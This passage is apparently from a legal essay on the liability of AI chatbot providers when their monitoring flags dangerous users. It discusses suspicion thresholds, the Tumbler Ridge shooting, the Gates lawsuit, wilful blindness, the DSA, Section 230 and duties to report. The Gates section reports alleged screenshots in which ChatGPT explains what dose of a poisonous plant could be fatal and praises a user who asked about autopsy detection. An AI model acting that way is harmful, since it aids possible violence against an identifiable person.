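English courts have set a low bar for suspicion. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a money-laundering case, the Court of Appeal held that a person suspects something if she thinks there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true. An eight per cent chance meets that test. Knowledge is harder to establish, partly because nobody can know something that is false. If one user with two flags is honest, a reviewer may firmly believe that he is a criminal but cannot know it.

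| Stage | Chance that the account is criminal | Suspicion | Belief that crime is likely | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | About 1 in 100,000 | No | No | No |
| One flag | 8 per cent | Yes | Only if "likely" means a real possibility | No |
| Two independent flags | 99 per cent | Yes | Yes | Arguable, since the flags may not show what the crime is |
| A reviewer reads the user's plan | Close to certain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

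The table assumes that someone at the company has seen the flags and understands how reliable they are, because a score that no employee reads isn't the company's belief. But that person may not need to open each file. Suppose a manager knows that 81 of the 82 accounts in a queue belong to criminals, and leaves them all running because her staff are busy. Although she hasn't seen any names, she believes that each account in the queue is probably criminal. That is different from believing only that a hundred accounts among a million are criminal, and a court could reasonably treat hers as a belief about particular accounts.

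The company's next step matters more for a hosted chatbot than it did for the Cyberbunker's operators, who learned about their customers' crimes after renting out the servers, because each new answer is a new act of help. If the manager lets the chatbot keep writing a fraudster's messages, she could be guilty in England of assisting crime. In Germany, the usual leeway for everyday services would no longer protect her if she knew he wanted the service only for fraud. An American prosecutor would still have to show something closer to purpose.

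Leaving the account open isn't always complicity, though. The fraudster may only be asking for a recipe, or the police may want to watch him, or the reviewers may need a few days. If the company bans him, he may also come back under another name, and the company then has to find him again.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for "furtherance of violent activities" (Associated Press, *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026). The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, and some employees urged the company to alert the Canadian police (Giansante, *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*). OpenAI's policy required signs of "credible and imminent planning" before it would contact police. The company decided there were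 none and banned the account without telling the authorities.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and six people at a school, then herself. OpenAI discovered her second account only after the police had named her, and then reported it to them.

In June, OpenAI staff knew about an alarming user and stopped serving her account. The company later served her through a different account, apparently without recognising her. A tool offence requires the supplier to hold the required belief at the time of supply, so a prosecutor would struggle to build a case on these facts unless someone at the company had connected the accounts.

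That leaves the decision not to call the police, which is a failure to act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that German criminal law punishes a failure to act only where there was a legal duty to prevent the harm. English and American law are broadly similar, and Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report dangerous users.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it found the account today. The company had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing a target, a weapon or a date with the chatbot. She dated that work to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, which suggests that it began before the shooting. She didn't mention any review of accounts banned while the old criteria applied.

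Victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, their families and British Columbia have sued OpenAI in California. Survivors claim that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). If that is true, the leaders' involvement matters because many legal systems attribute a senior manager's state of mind to the company, but not a junior reviewer's.

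In September OpenAI asked for the cases to be dismissed, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia's courts (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 7 December it argued that it had no "special duty to warn" of the kind a psychotherapist has. It added that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). Those figures are good evidence that OpenAI did not want to help her, but the plaintiffs could reply that 1,800 refusals to one person should have prompted somebody to look at her again.

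No prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI over the shooting. The only reported charge is for conspiracy, against a 30-year-old man from Washington state (Holliday (2026), in *‘I shot them’*).

American prosecutors sometimes charge people directly for harm they were warned about, without treating them as accomplices. Just Security gives two examples. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour, following repeated warnings to her and about 30 earlier incidents. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fuel-tank fire in its Pinto car, although prosecutors alleged that its executives knew about the flaw. OpenAI's review in June 2025 resembles the warnings Knoller received, but Knoller was holding her dogs' leads, whereas the shooter made her own decisions.

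### The Gates lawsuit

James Gates, of North Carolina, sued OpenAI in a California court in November 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to poison him. He says he fell violently ill and, months later, found a handwritten list of substances and doses, headed with reminders to "clear all convos" and log out of ChatGPT. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, he filed screenshots in which the chatbot explains how much of a poisonous plant could be fatal. When the user asked whether the plant would show up in an autopsy, the chatbot praised her for asking "for exactly the right reason".

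Prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. OpenAI replied to the lawsuit that it had banned the user and given the police information for their investigation, but it did not say when it imposed the ban.

That date could matter a good deal, because Gates can argue that OpenAI knew of a threat to one identifiable man if its staff read the conversations as they happened. If they read them only after the police became involved, monitoring didn't give OpenAI that knowledge in time to act. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a complaint that also attacks the product itself, alleging that OpenAI put engagement before safety, and that argument doesn't require anyone to have monitored the conversations.

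Even a reviewer might not have been able to tell from the messages alone whether they came from a poisoner or a frightened woman. Gates acknowledges that his wife said she was asking to protect herself, because he might poison her. No court has found that a crime took place.

In a third suit, filed in April, a woman claimed that OpenAI knew a stalker who used ChatGPT was dangerous (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*).

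### Looking away on purpose

Courts have long treated suppliers who deliberately avoid finding out as if they knew, a doctrine called wilful blindness. The US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a French firm's fryer that it had bought outside the US, where products usually carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him that its fryer was a copy.

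Pentalpha lost. The Court took its test from criminal law, under which a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Ignoring a known risk isn't enough.

A manager at the invented provider meets this test by seeing the 82 accounts with two flags and ordering staff not to open them. One flag isn't enough, because 8 per cent isn't a high probability. A company that never installed a classifier is even less likely to meet the test. It is certain that some accounts are criminal, but it doesn't believe there is a high probability that any particular account is. The doctrine therefore covers a company only if it starts looking and then stops.

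Agreements not to keep data are usually innocent under this test. A hospital, for example, has good reason to want its patients' conversations deleted. A provider would look much less innocent if it offered the same terms to a customer whose account had just been flagged twice for fraud.

### Protecting companies that look

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online intermediaries, reduces the legal risk of monitoring users. A company that stores information for users isn't liable for illegal content if it has no actual knowledge of it, or if it acts quickly once it finds out. For damages claims, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent is enough to trigger the duty to act, but general awareness that some users store illegal material is not. Under Article 7, a company doesn't lose this protection merely because it runs its own checks in good faith and with care.

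Article 7 protects a company's decision to look for illegal content, but a reviewer who reads an illegal post still has actual knowledge of it, and the company must act.

The protection has a large gap for chatbots because it covers only information that a user provides. A user's prompts and uploaded files qualify, but the chatbot's answers probably don't, because the company's own model generated them. Britain's exemption for companies that unknowingly host image generators has the same limit.

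American law raises a similar dispute. Section 230 of the Communications Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, but it doesn't protect a service that is even partly responsible for creating the information. During argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have taken the same view. The opposing argument is that a model only recombines other people's words when a user asks it to, much as a search engine summarizes a web page. That description is strained when the model writes a new message to a particular pensioner.

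Section 230 separately protects good-faith moderation, regardless of who wrote the text. That protection stops a banned user from suing over the ban, but it doesn't prevent prosecutors from using what a reviewer read before imposing it. Section 230 doesn't limit federal criminal law, but it can limit state prosecutions. If a court decided that it covered generated text, a state case like the one Florida is investigating could fail on that ground.

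### Duties to report

A legislature can also require companies to report what they learn. US federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national centre once they have actual knowledge of it, and punishes those that knowingly and wilfully fail to do so. It doesn't require them to search for such material. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting company must promptly tell the authorities if it learns something that makes it suspect a crime threatening somebody's life or safety, including one that is "likely to take place".

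Giansante argues that Canada should impose such a duty on AI companies, as it already does on banks for money laundering and on health professionals for dangerous patients. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)). Bill C-34, a federal bill introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence (paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)).

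The usefulness of such a duty would depend on its threshold. If the invented provider had to report every account it suspected, the police would receive 1,090 names, about 1,000 of them belonging to honest users. British banks can be prosecuted for failing to report suspicion, and the authorities receive more than 800,000 reports a year. If the duty began at two flags, the police would receive 82 names, 81 of them belonging to criminals, but the provider would not have to report the other 19 criminals.

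A British bank can also report a payment it finds suspicious and ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make it. If the agency agrees, or doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank commits no money-laundering offence by making the payment. A similar procedure could help an AI provider that wants to keep a suspect's account open so that detectives can watch it.

Before that point, a defence for acting promptly would protect a provider that reviewed a flag within a reasonable time and then blocked the harmful requests, closed the account or called the police. What counts as a reasonable time would have to depend on the number of flags. At ChatGPT's size, the invented error rates would produce about 1.3 million flags, and spending five minutes on each would occupy about 2,700 people for a week.

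| Rule | Company that never looks | Company that looks and acts | Company that looks and does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain knowledge test | Safe | At risk until it acts | Guilty if knowledge is enough |
| Wilful blindness | Safe, unless it strongly suspected a particular user | No change | Cannot escape by leaving the file unopened |
| Digital Services Act, for stored user content | Keeps its protection | Keeps its protection | Loses its protection |
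| Duty to report what it knows | Has nothing to report | Complies by reporting | Breaks the law |
| Prompt-action defence | Does not need it | Has a defence | Has no defence |
| Defence of taking all reasonable steps | Will probably fail | Good prospects | Will probably fail |

Only the last rule disadvantages a company that never monitors its users, because liability under it depends on the company's conduct rather than its knowledge. The others reduce the legal risk of monitoring or increase the legal risk of ignoring what it reveals. A legislature that wants companies to monitor would have to combine a prompt-action defence with some duty to take precautions.

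### The cost to everyone else

More monitoring means strangers read more private conversations. In the invented example, staff who review every flag read the messages of about 1,000 honest people to find 90 criminals. People discuss their illnesses and marriages with chatbots, and someone troubled by violent thoughts may stop asking for help if he expects the police to visit.

People other than a company's reviewers can also see the conversations it keeps. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats (CP24 (2026), *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). She rejected OpenAI's argument, which relied on a federal law on stored communications, and allowed only narrow redactions, for example of advice on making weapons (Faisal (2026), *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*).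 The public has a stronger interest in those chats than in the messages of Gates's wife, whom no court has convicted of anything, but screenshots of her messages are now attached to a lawsuit.

A legal duty to search raises a constitutional problem in the United States. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so a provider that chooses to scan its users' messages doesn't need a warrant. If Congress compelled the scanning, defendants could argue that the company was acting for the government and ask courts to exclude the evidence. Congress avoided much of that risk in the child-abuse law by requiring providers to report the material they find but not to search for it.

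How much intrusion is justified also depends on the crime. Reading a thousand innocent conversations may be justified to find ninety people planning to kill, but probably not to find ninety people trying to read a former partner's email. A rule limited to threats to somebody's life or safety, as Article 18 is, would have covered the June 2025 conversations if the reviewers suspected a real attack, but would not cover most ordinary users' quarrels, novels and bad jokes.
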